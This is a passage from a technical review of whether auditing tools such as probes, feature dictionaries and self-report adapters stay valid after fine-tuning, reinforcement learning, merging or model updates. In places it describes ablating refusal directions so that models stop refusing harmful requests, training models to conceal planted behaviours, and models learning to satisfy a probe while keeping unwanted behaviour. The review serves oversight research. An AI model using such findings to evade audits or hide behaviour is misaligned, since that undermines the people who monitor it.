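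The dictionary failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues point to an unusually large difference between the two versions' weights. A forum post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also reports poor overall transfer for this model, although some individual features may have survived. The size of the weight change is easy to compute and might give an auditor an early warning, but the evidence here comes from only one failed transfer.

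Dictionaries transferred better in Gemma 2, the next generation of the same family. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public collection of dictionaries for these models, found that those trained on the base model also worked on the chat version. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined Dream-7B, a diffusion model, which writes by filling in masked tokens instead of always adding the next one. A dictionary trained on the base version did about as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, except at the deepest layer.

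### Feature drift

A dictionary can reconstruct a successor's activations accurately even when its feature labels have become misleading. *Gemma Scope* suggested that fine-tuning mainly changes the weight given to old features and adds a few new ones for chat. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The dictionaries it used had 65,536 features, with 100 active on each token.

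The feature dictionary explained less of the variation for two reasons: the text was of a new kind, and the model had changed. Moving from ordinary web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, increased the share of unexplained variation by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the text, and an auditor could have avoided some of it before any further training by building the dictionary partly on conversations.

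Similar activations can't be the whole explanation for the successful transfer. On 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Galichin and colleagues looked at these tokens more closely and compared the features that were active in each model. If F is the set of active features in the base model and F′ the set in the chat model, they measured the overlap as

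|F ∩ F′| / |F ∪ F′|

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, this means that roughly 18 to 67 of them were the same. Galichin and colleagues call this change in when features are active "feature drift".

On the same tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction error was 30–70% as large as the distance between the base and chat activations. The dictionary captured something specific to the chat model, but its error was large enough to hide much of what fine-tuning had changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that raw activations stayed closely aligned after substantial fine-tuning, while the active features of a fixed dictionary changed much more.

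Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, making one list for the base version of Gemma-2-2B and another for the chat version. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the features on each list into an estimate of the direction that controls refusal, then removed that direction from the chat model's activations. Removing the estimate based on the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one based on the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. The old dictionary contained features that could control refusal, but an auditor who chose which ones to monitor by studying the base model would have watched mostly the wrong ones.

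### Which content is most exposed

A fixed probe or feature dictionary seems most likely to stay valid when it is used to detect a property of the input text that the base model already represented, and less likely when it is used to detect behaviour that post-training created or reorganised.

Du and colleagues found this contrast within one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its chat version refused 98% of harmful requests. Refusals fell to 1% when they removed the chat model's own refusal direction from its activations, but only to 95% when they removed the base model's. On harmless requests, adding the chat model's direction raised refusals from zero to 100%, while adding the base model's raised them to 8%. These experiments steer the model instead of reading it, but the two directions also had a very low cosine similarity, so a probe along the base model's direction would probably detect little of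 what makes the chat model refuse.

This seems to conflict with Tsatsos's finding that the safety direction turned by no more than 35°. Both studies computed the direction by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from averages on harmful ones, but Tsatsos took the activations from the end of the prompt itself, while Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the direction that best controlled the response.

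*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) supports this explanation. It compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. On the text's tokens, moving a probe to the post-trained model lowered d′ by at most 0.15, which would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. At the position where the model produces its answer, post-training had reorganised the information and sometimes degraded it.

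The models' own answers got worse at the same time, with d′ falling by 0.34 on average. A probe on the text can therefore stay accurate while the behaviour an auditor hopes to predict from it changes. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onwards, the activations after the text carried the change in the answers, and those of the text itself did not.

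Different post-training methods can also produce different refusal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), trained the models to prefer good answers over bad ones.

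In all three model families, each training method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training with written reasoning gave the most distinct direction, but the directions from the two methods without reasoning also differed considerably from each other. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 (angles of 37° and 44°). A probe's success on one successor is therefore limited evidence that it will work on another with the same parent and a similar purpose.

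The best layer to read could also change. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in layers 22 to 30 after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but after training with reasoning it grew gradually across the layers without a sharp peak. A probe fixed at one layer could work on one of these successors but miss much of the signal in another.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method because they tried to keep the data the same, but supervised fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 from a safety dataset. They also did not move a probe from one model to another, so the study shows that refusal mechanisms differ but not how much accuracy an unchanged probe would lose.

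### Several changes at once

Released models make it hard to tell which training step disrupts a probe or feature dictionary. Llama's chat version went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while DeepSeek's distilled models had only supervised fine-tuning, but on very different data. Tsatsos excluded checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely changed.

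Some developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used such checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to test whether probes could identify which item in a prompt belonged to which name. The accuracy of frozen and refitted probes changed differently from stage to stage. But each stage can change the data as well as the training objective, and Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these comparisons do not isolate the objective's effect.

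The choice of model families may also make transfer look easier than it is. Three of Tsatsos's four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 series, where Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries lost very little when transferred. They attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data, which would leave less for chat training to change. Tsatsos's probe for Llama, the one model from outside the series, also transferred well, but that is a single example.

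The tests by Tsatsos and by Kissane and colleagues mostly used plain text, without the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Laubrock cites earlier work suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at those tokens. An inspection tool in everyday use would process them in every conversation, so its performance could drop more than these tests suggest.

All these successors share a parent with the model the reader was built on, unlike the separately developed models in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026). But most of the comparisons cover only the step from a base model to its first chat or reasoning version, not the more routine update in which a developer trains an existing chat model further. The properties that transferred well, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, were also ones the base model could already represent. No one planted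 a new secret or goal in these successors, so we can't tell from these results whether an old reader would detect one.

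## Fixed readers tested at later points of a training run

Comparing a released model with its parent covers only the start and end of training. Researchers who test a fixed reader at several points in a training run can also see how quickly the reader loses accuracy and which kinds of training cause the loss.

### How far training moves the weights

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96% of the weights were the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect the main reason is that reinforcement learning mostly trains a model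 on text close to what it would have written anyway, whereas supervised fine-tuning data often comes from elsewhere.

These figures partly reflect rounding. Models usually store their weights in the bfloat16 format, in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4–0.8%, so changes much smaller than that disappear. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a method suited to this format and found that 36–92% stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from long runs on a small reasoning model. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, regardless of the algorithm.

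A fixed reader can fail even if few weights change. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output number is a sum of 4,096 weighted terms. If training changes 20% of the weights, spread evenly, it alters about 820 terms in every sum, so every number in the activation can change. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly all the weight matrices, and these changes averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A change of such high rank can affect the output for almost any input direction, including the ones an adapter uses. Researchers have to look at the activations to see how large the effect is, because the number of changed weights doesn't show it.

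### How far it moves the activations

The activations of the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos excluded had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's (an angle of about 1°), and the AUC of the base model's probe changed by at most 0.002 on these checkpoints. For the distilled models in the same preliminary run, the average cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96 (38° to 16°). Tsatsos warns against generalizing from these reinforcement-learning checkpoints to reinforcement learning as a whole.

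Other comparisons gave similar results. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained models to similar performance on a new task by different methods, then measured whether each model still placed the same Wikipedia paragraphs close to one another. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. *PRISM* (2026) used a related measure on three models that had gone through mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, and found no further change when reinforcement learning followed.

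However, neither measure can establish that a fixed reader still works. Both depend only on the positions of activations relative to one another, so they would miss a rotation like the one that made McCann's feature dictionaries fail. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that the reader still works, though a low score is reason to doubt it.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) is more relevant to probes because it measured the directions for concepts such as sycophancy and power-seeking. Supervised fine-tuning shifted several of these directions and reduced the distance between contrasting examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, largely preserved both the directions and the distance. Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model fell in between. The directions changed most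 where behaviour changed most, so a large change in behaviour is a reason to retest an old probe.

Information about reasoning errors also remained readable during this kind of training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in maths problems and trained probes to detect them. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. The model changed only modestly over the run, with its first-try accuracy on maths problems rising from 58.0% to 61.3%.

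There is less evidence about training on human preferences. Four of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied were trained with DPO or KTO, and 81–96% of their weights stayed the same. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the published stages of OLMo-2-7B and found that probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through DPO and reinforcement learning. Neither result shows what a long run of RLHF with a reward model would do to a fixed reader.

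### A probe that went stale during reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested a probe over the course of reinforcement learning on a coding reward, and here the probe clearly became outdated. As in their comparison of training stages, the prompts paired names with items, and the probe had to identify the item paired with a given name. It read the activation at the last token of the question, which followed some distracting words.

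The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell at every checkpoint, from 86.4% to 71.4%. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. Refitting therefore reduced the drop in accuracy from 15.0 to 7.2 percentage points, or by 52%.

That is much less than the near-complete recovery in Duan's experiments. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison can't show whether the other half of the loss comes from a rotation or from lost information. In a separate measurement over 2,400 steps of the coding run, they found no clear trend in the accuracy of refitted probes.

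The model's own accuracy on the task also fell, from 59.0% to 51.0% with ten pairs in the prompt, so part of the refitted probe's decline might reflect a real change in the model.

The coding reward did not depend on the probe. Using a frozen probe as a training target is a harder case, because the model can learn to satisfy the probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found.

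### Why some probes survive reinforcement learning and others don't

A turn of 1° would be unlikely to lower a probe's score by 15 percentage points, so the activations in the coding run must have moved further than those in Tsatsos's checkpoints, at least along the directions the probe used. "Reinforcement learning" covers short runs that barely change a model and long ones that change most of its weights. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes that GRPO, the algorithm used in the coding run, does not guarantee that a direction found before training will stay fixed.

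The average cosine can also stay high despite a change that would break a probe. Activations from different prompts often share a large component. Suppose this component accounts for 99% of an activation's squared length, and the remaining 1% distinguishes one prompt from another. If training rotated that remainder by 90° and left the shared component alone, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 0.99, but a probe that relied on the remainder would be useless. A high average cosine is therefore weak evidence that a probe still works, unless the direction the probe reads is also checked. Tsatsos's result avoids this problem because the safety direction itself also kept a cosine of at least 0.999.

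The tasks also differed. Tsatsos's probe made a yes-or-no judgement, while Ravulapalli and Chadha's coding probe had to pick the right item from many, so a modest shift could let a wrong item outscore the right one. The coding probe also read the point just before the model answered, where Laubrock found more reorganisation than in the text itself. These differences would make the coding probe more vulnerable even if both models had changed by the same amount.

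### An adapter carried through pretraining

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing an old adapter on later checkpoints, though it had a different purpose. Developers want to know during pretraining how well a model would do on benchmarks, but generating and grading thousands of answers at every checkpoint is slow. Liu, Lun and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of probe to predict, from a question alone, how often the model would answer it correctly. They got the true success rates for training by generating eight answers per question.

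One fixed reader is a LoRA probe, which adds a trained correction BA to the model's weights W and uses a final layer to turn the last token's activation into a predicted success rate. When Liu and colleagues moved this probe to a later checkpoint, the same correction had to work with weights W + D, where D is the change from further training. A self-report adapter moved to a later checkpoint must also work with changed weights, although it outputs a sentence instead of a number.

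The other, which they call a submodel probe, is a small separate transformer that leaves the audited model unchanged. Each of its layers receives its own previous state plus a compressed copy of the activations at the matching layer of the audited model:

Z_k = Decoder_k(Z_{k−1} + P_k H_k)

Here H_k is the audited model's activations at layer k, P_k is a trained matrix that reduces their size, and Z_k is the probe's state. The last state gives the prediction. Further training of the audited model changes the probe's input, as it does for an activation oracle, but not the probe's weights.

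The table gives AUC for OLMo-3-7B, averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A question counts as positive if the model answers it correctly at least half the time.

| Probe | 200,000 steps | 600,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | 1,400,000 steps | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, trained at 200,000 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| LoRA, refitted | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | – |
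| Submodel, trained at 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Submodel, refitted | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | – |

By the end of pretraining, the old LoRA probe had lost about three-fifths of its lead over chance. A new LoRA probe trained at 1,400,000 steps did as well as the old one had at 200,000, so the old probe had gone stale rather than the task becoming harder for this design. Even the new probe dropped from 0.67 to 0.63 on the final checkpoint.

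Liu and colleagues' explanation for the difference is similar to the theory of parameter interference. The LoRA probe learns a correction for particular weights, and the correction becomes outdated as those weights drift. The submodel works with the activations, which they believe change more smoothly. If they are right, self-report adapters should be more fragile than activation oracles.

But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The submodel was the better probe from the start, and it had its own transformer layers and access to activations from throughout the model. It may also have relied more on features that make a question hard for any checkpoint. A probe that detected hard questions would keep a good AUC even if it captured nothing about how the model had changed.

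Another test by Liu and colleagues gives some support to this concern. They damaged the checkpoint at 800,000 steps by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's average success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the submodel probe's prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. The probe still ranked the questions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 before the damage.

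Submodel probes also held up on another model, Apertus-8B, where one trained at step 400,000 scored 0.78 at that step and 0.74 at step 2,627,000. They also held up during the training of OLMo-3's instruction-following and reasoning versions. Liu and colleagues report the LoRA probe's decay only over pretraining, which changes a model far more than a typical fine-tune, so an adapter trained on a finished model may not decay at the same rate.

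### Truth probes on models with edited beliefs

An old reader can also lose accuracy because the model's beliefs have changed. Researchers use training on invented documents to plant a belief or behaviour in a model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied models trained on tens of thousands of such documents, which described a fictional AI model called PRISM-4 and its fictional developer, Nexus Research.

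The researchers either fine-tuned the chat model directly on the documents or trained a LoRA on the base model and then added it to the chat model, a method they call grafting. In a second stage, they used either KTO or supervised fine-tuning to train the models to conceal their planted behaviour.

The researchers first fitted truth probes to the unmodified chat models, using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. They then applied probes from many of the middle and later layers, unchanged, to the edited models.

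The probes remained almost perfect on plain statements of the kind used in training. For Qwen3-14B, AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.98 after direct fine-tuning and to 0.99 after grafting. The drop was larger when a system prompt introduced the assistant as PRISM-4, with AUC falling from 0.97 on the unmodified model to 0.87 after direct fine-tuning, so testing the probe only on plain statements would have missed most of this loss.

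The probes had more trouble with statements about whether a person, company or object was real. The table shows how well they separated real entities, such as Marie Curie, from famous fictional ones and from names the researchers made up. The figures are AUC, averaged over four planted behaviours.

| Stage | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, grafted | Llama-3.3-70B, direct | Llama-3.3-70B, grafted |
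|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After the invented documents | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| After concealment training with KTO | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After concealment training with supervised fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Much of the drop from 0.84 to 0.65 may have occurred because the model itself got worse at telling made-up entities from real ones, rather than because the probe went stale. When the researchers asked Qwen whether made-up entities were real or fictional, the probability it gave to "real" rose from about 6% to 60% after direct fine-tuning. A working truth probe should then also separate such entities from real ones less well. The probe's success on plain facts makes this explanation more likely.

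The model's answers and the probe's scores differ on which group changed more. In the model's answers, real entities stayed at about 91% while the made-up ones became much more believable. In the probe's scores, the made-up entities rose only from 45% to 50%, while the real ones fell from 76% to 60%. A general downward shift in the probe's scores, on top of the change in belief, would produce this pattern. The scores would then correctly reflect the narrower gap but mislead about which group had moved.

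After the supervised concealment training, Qwen's probe separated real entities from the others better than it had on the unmodified model, even though the model's own answers separated real from made-up entities less clearly. Nutter and colleagues did not refit the probes on the edited models, so they can't say how much of any change came from the probes. For a property such as truth, refitting a probe would also require labels for what the model now believes, which can differ from what is true.

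### Feature dictionaries over repeated training

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested whether small changes add up over several rounds. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on text the previous generation had produced. A parallel series received the same amount of training on real text. They applied the original model's feature dictionaries to both series.

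They derive the cost of an old dictionary for a simplified case, a linear autoencoder that keeps only k directions of the activations and discards the rest. Let P₀ be the projection onto the k directions with the most variation in the original model, and let Pₜ be the best such projection at generation t. If Σₜ is the covariance matrix of the activations at generation t, centred on their average, the staleness penalty is

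S(t) = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Σₜ]

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the variation the best current projection keeps minus the variation the old one keeps. The penalty is therefore never negative, and it is zero if the old projection still keeps as much variation as the best current one.

An example with two directions and k = 1 shows how it behaves. Suppose the activations have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along the other. The best projection keeps the first direction and has an error of 1. If the old projection lies at an angle θ to that direction, its additional error is

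S = (4 − 1) sin²θ

At 10°, the penalty is only 0.09. At 30° it is 0.75, which raises the total error from 1 to 1.75. If the two variances were equal, rotation would add no error. With more directions, the penalty depends on the sum of sin²θ over all k angles between the old and new subspaces. It is at least that sum times the gap between the smallest variance worth keeping and the largest one discarded, and at most that sum times the gap between the largest and smallest variances overall.

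Sparse autoencoders aren't linear, so the formula doesn't give their exact error, but the experimental results followed the pattern it suggests. In Pythia, the old dictionaries did worse on models trained on their own text than on models trained on real text, and the gap grew over successive generations. This happened with all three dictionary designs, and the widest dictionary lost the most. When Gupte and colleagues briefly retrained the dictionaries on each generation's activations, most of the gap in reconstruction disappeared, which suggests that the old dictionaries were out of date.

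Comparing the two series isolates the effect of training on the model's own text, but it also subtracts any staleness that ordinary continued training causes. Equal drift in both series would register as zero damage, even if the dictionary had become useless for both. The training was also harsher than a normal update. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.13 times that of the model trained on real text, and Gemma's was 1.46 times as high.

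After a dictionary was updated, its individual features weren't always as useful as before. In Pythia, a probe that used all the features of the updated dictionary could still identify properties of a text about as well as in the series trained on real text. A probe limited to the one or two most useful features did worse, because the information had spread over more features. Gupte and colleagues point out that two dictionaries can span the same subspace, and so reconstruct activations equally well, but divide the information differently among their features. An auditor who watches a single feature for a warning sign could therefore miss that sign even after the reconstruction score has recovered.

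The effect in Gemma depended on the layer. At layer 5, the original dictionary worked almost as well as it did in the series trained on real text. The gap between the two series was moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19, where it grew with each generation. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent the form of the text, which differs little between human and machine writing, while later layers represent meaning and context. Auditors are often most interested in these later layers.

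## What ordinary task adapters show about base-model updates and merging

Most adapters teach a model a task, such as sorting news articles or solving maths problems. When a developer updates the underlying model, a task adapter has the same problem as a self-report adapter, because its correction BA was fitted to the old weights. Researchers have studied task adapters for longer and can measure their failures more easily because the test questions have known answers.

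### Reusing an old adapter on an updated model

Direct reuse means loading the old adapter onto the updated model unchanged, and it takes less compute than any other response to an update. The alternative is to retrain the adapter, which Xu and colleagues say takes about four hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a company with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 processor-hours after every update.

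According to *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), Apple's documentation ties each adapter for its on-device model to one version of that model, which changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. To measure what happens when an adapter is reused after an update, Chen and colleagues trained a personal adapter for each of 19 people to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film. They then moved the adapters from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release with the same architecture. Most comparisons of released successors left out routine updates like this one. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and it fell for 18 of the 19 people. Of the films that the adapters had tagged correctly on the old model, they got 23% wrong on the new one.

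Xu and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B and an adapter trained on it, then continued pretraining the model on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order, with 6,000 steps on each. After each stage they added the original adapter and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original model. It did best after the news articles, although by then the model had been through all four updates. Xu and colleagues suggest that news resembles Llama's original training data more closely. If so, the amount of further training doesn't reliably predict how much worse an adapter will do, and a later update can reverse some of the loss. But they tried only one order, so they can't separate the effect of each kind of text from its place in the sequence.

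The old adapter also did better than no adapter after every update, but that is a weak baseline. In the same researchers' main experiments, Llama without an adapter scored 26.2% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Using the old adapter as a starting point

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues tested how quickly an old adapter could be brought up to date. They updated Llama-3.1-8B on three collections of instructions and answers, then trained adapters for six tasks on each updated model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

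| Data used for the update | No adapter | New adapter from scratch | Old adapter, trained further | ReLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 29.8 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| AlpacaGPT4 | 29.0 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| OpenPlatypus | 28.7 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 89.9 |

ReLoRA, their own method, starts from a mixture of the old adapter and the update itself:

α · (the update, compressed to the adapter's rank) + β · (the old adapter)

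ReLoRA tries 20 pairs of α and β on a small validation set, keeps the best, and then trains the adapter further, at first holding it close to this starting point. It improves accuracy only slightly but saves a lot of time. For the OpenOrca update, training all six adapters from scratch took 12,628 minutes, while ReLoRA took 5,437, including the search. Continuing to train the old adapters took about 6,700, so most of the saving came from reusing them.

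The best β was between 1.4 and 1.9 in every case, so the old adapter worked best with its correction strengthened by 40–90%. Xu and colleagues think this compensates for the shift in the model's activations. An auditor could strengthen a self-report adapter in the same way with almost no extra work, but that might also produce more false confessions, and we can't tell from these experiments whether it would.

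One comparison by Xu and colleagues probably makes direct reuse look worse than it is. They report 52.4% accuracy on MMLU with α and β both set to 1, which they describe as naive addition, and 73.4% with the best values. But the updated model already contains the update, so setting α to 1 seems to add it a second time. Direct reuse corresponds to α = 0 and β = 1.

All these updates were continued pretraining, which Xu and colleagues did with LoRA in the main experiments because their hardware couldn't train every weight. They expect ReLoRA to work after RLHF too, but did not test it.

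### Training adapters to survive updates

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied which part an update disturbs. They trained the same kind of maths adapter on Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and on two versions of InternLM, then compared activations between versions. The attention activations looked similar. The feed-forward activations differed, and many feed-forward layers that increased the size of the activations in one version reduced it in the other.

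Gu and colleagues interpret this using an older idea that attention captures how tokens relate to one another, while feed-forward layers store knowledge. On this view, an update mostly rearranges stored knowledge, and an adapter fails because it relied on the old arrangement. Their evidence is mainly a visual comparison of activation patterns, which supports the general contrast between attention and feed-forward layers better than it supports this explanation.

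Their method, Trans-PEFT, makes the adapter rely less on any particular part of the feed-forward layers. While the adapter trains on the old model, the method randomly sets some of each feed-forward layer's internal values to zero, or skips a layer's feed-forward part altogether. Skipping with a probability of 0.2 worked best. This masking stops when training ends, and the adapter is then attached to the new model without retraining.

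The table shows the percentage accuracy of LoRA adapters moved from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. The first three rows cover eight common-sense tests. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Test | Old adapter, old model | Old adapter, new model | Trans-PEFT adapter, new model | New adapter, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 | 18.1 | 63.3 | 72.6 |
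| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 93.1 | 35.4 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Average of the other six | 84.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| HumanEval | 62.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 75.0 |

Reusing the old adapter directly averaged 69.1% over the eight common-sense tests, compared with 85.1% for new adapters and 84.3% for Trans-PEFT. BoolQ and HellaSwag account for almost nine-tenths of the loss, and on the other six tests the old adapter did nearly as well as before. Its 18% score on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers in many cases. An auditor who checked only the other six tests would have concluded that the adapter still worked.

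The type of adapter mattered too. With DoRA, a LoRA variant that separates the size of a weight change from its direction, direct reuse averaged only 55.2%, and Trans-PEFT raised this to 85.9%.

On HumanEval, the old adapter did better on Qwen2.5 than on Qwen2. The adapter may have contributed little to this result, because Qwen2.5 is better at programming and the comparison includes no score for it without an adapter. The same doubt applies to some of Trans-PEFT's success, since an adapter that barely affected a strong new model could score well on a task the model could already do.

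Gu and colleagues also treat Qwen2.5-7B as descended from Qwen2-7B, which is less certain than it looks. Sweeney found almost no matching coordinates between the 1.5-billion-parameter models of the two generations, though the similar attention activations suggest that the 7-billion-parameter versions are related. If they aren't, the failures of direct reuse come from mismatched coordinates and are weak evidence about ordinary further training. Gu and colleagues don't expect their method to work when a developer pretrains a new model from scratch, as Meta did when it moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

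They also prove an upper limit on how much an adapter's loss can change after an update. The proof assumes that the loss splits into separate parts for attention and the feed-forward layers. It therefore leaves out interactions between the two, which are one of the main things that could make a self-report adapter fail.

Trans-PEFT might not suit self-report adapters for another reason. Yoshida and colleagues copied activations between runs of a model to find what determined its reports about its own safety. The final judgement of "safer" or "riskier" depended mainly on the output of the late feed-forward layers' original weights. If self-report adapters generally work this way, they depend on the part of the model that updates disturb most. Trans-PEFT trains adapters to rely on that part less, which could remove some of the information they need.

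### Answers that turn from right to wrong

An update can leave average accuracy unchanged and still change many individual answers. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied what they call negative flips, questions that a model got right before an update and wrong after it. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right.

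Echterhoff and colleagues had trained a new adapter for each model with the same procedure, so stale adapters did not cause these flips. Retraining therefore restores average accuracy but does not bring back all the old answers. To reduce the flips, they trained the new adapter further, pulling it towards the old model's predictions where it predicted the wrong token and towards the new model's predictions elsewhere. This cut negative flips on HellaSwag to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The extra training helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one.

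An inspection adapter's average score could hide the same kind of exchange. If an adapter reports half of a set of planted behaviours both before and after an update, it may still have stopped reporting some dangerous ones and started reporting some harmless ones. Auditors should therefore compare results for each behaviour, even when they have trained a new adapter.

### How merging works and why it interferes

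Merging gives a model the effects of several training runs without training it again. If n models start from the same weights W and training changes them by Δ₁ to Δₙ, the usual merged model has the weights

W + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ

where each λ sets how strongly one change counts. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) uses this sum for LoRA adapters, with every λ equal to 1 by default. Averaging the weights of two models is the same operation with both λs equal to ½.

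With LoRA, the products BA have to be added, not the thin matrices themselves. Adding the matrices first would give

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and no training run ever produced the last two terms. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) advises against merging the matrices separately for a similar reason. It also cites evidence that LoRA adapters are harder to merge than fully fine-tuned models.

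Adding the weight changes from two training runs can cause two kinds of interference. If one run raises a weight by 0.4 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the merged weight rises by only 0.1, which suits neither task. Changes can also interfere when their signs agree. If two adapters respond to the same direction in the activations, an input along that direction activates both, and the combined effect may be twice what either adapter was trained to produce.

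In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) compared five merging methods on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They merged four public adapters, for maths, code, medicine and general language tasks. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Treatment of the weight changes | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge | None | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Plain sum | Adds all changes at full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 |
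| Task arithmetic | Adds all changes at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 |
| TIES | Drops the smallest changes, then any that conflict with the prevailing sign | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| DARE | Drops half the changes at random and enlarges the rest | 62.2 | 45.7 |
| MagMax | Keeps only the largest change to each weight | 68.5 | 52.4 |

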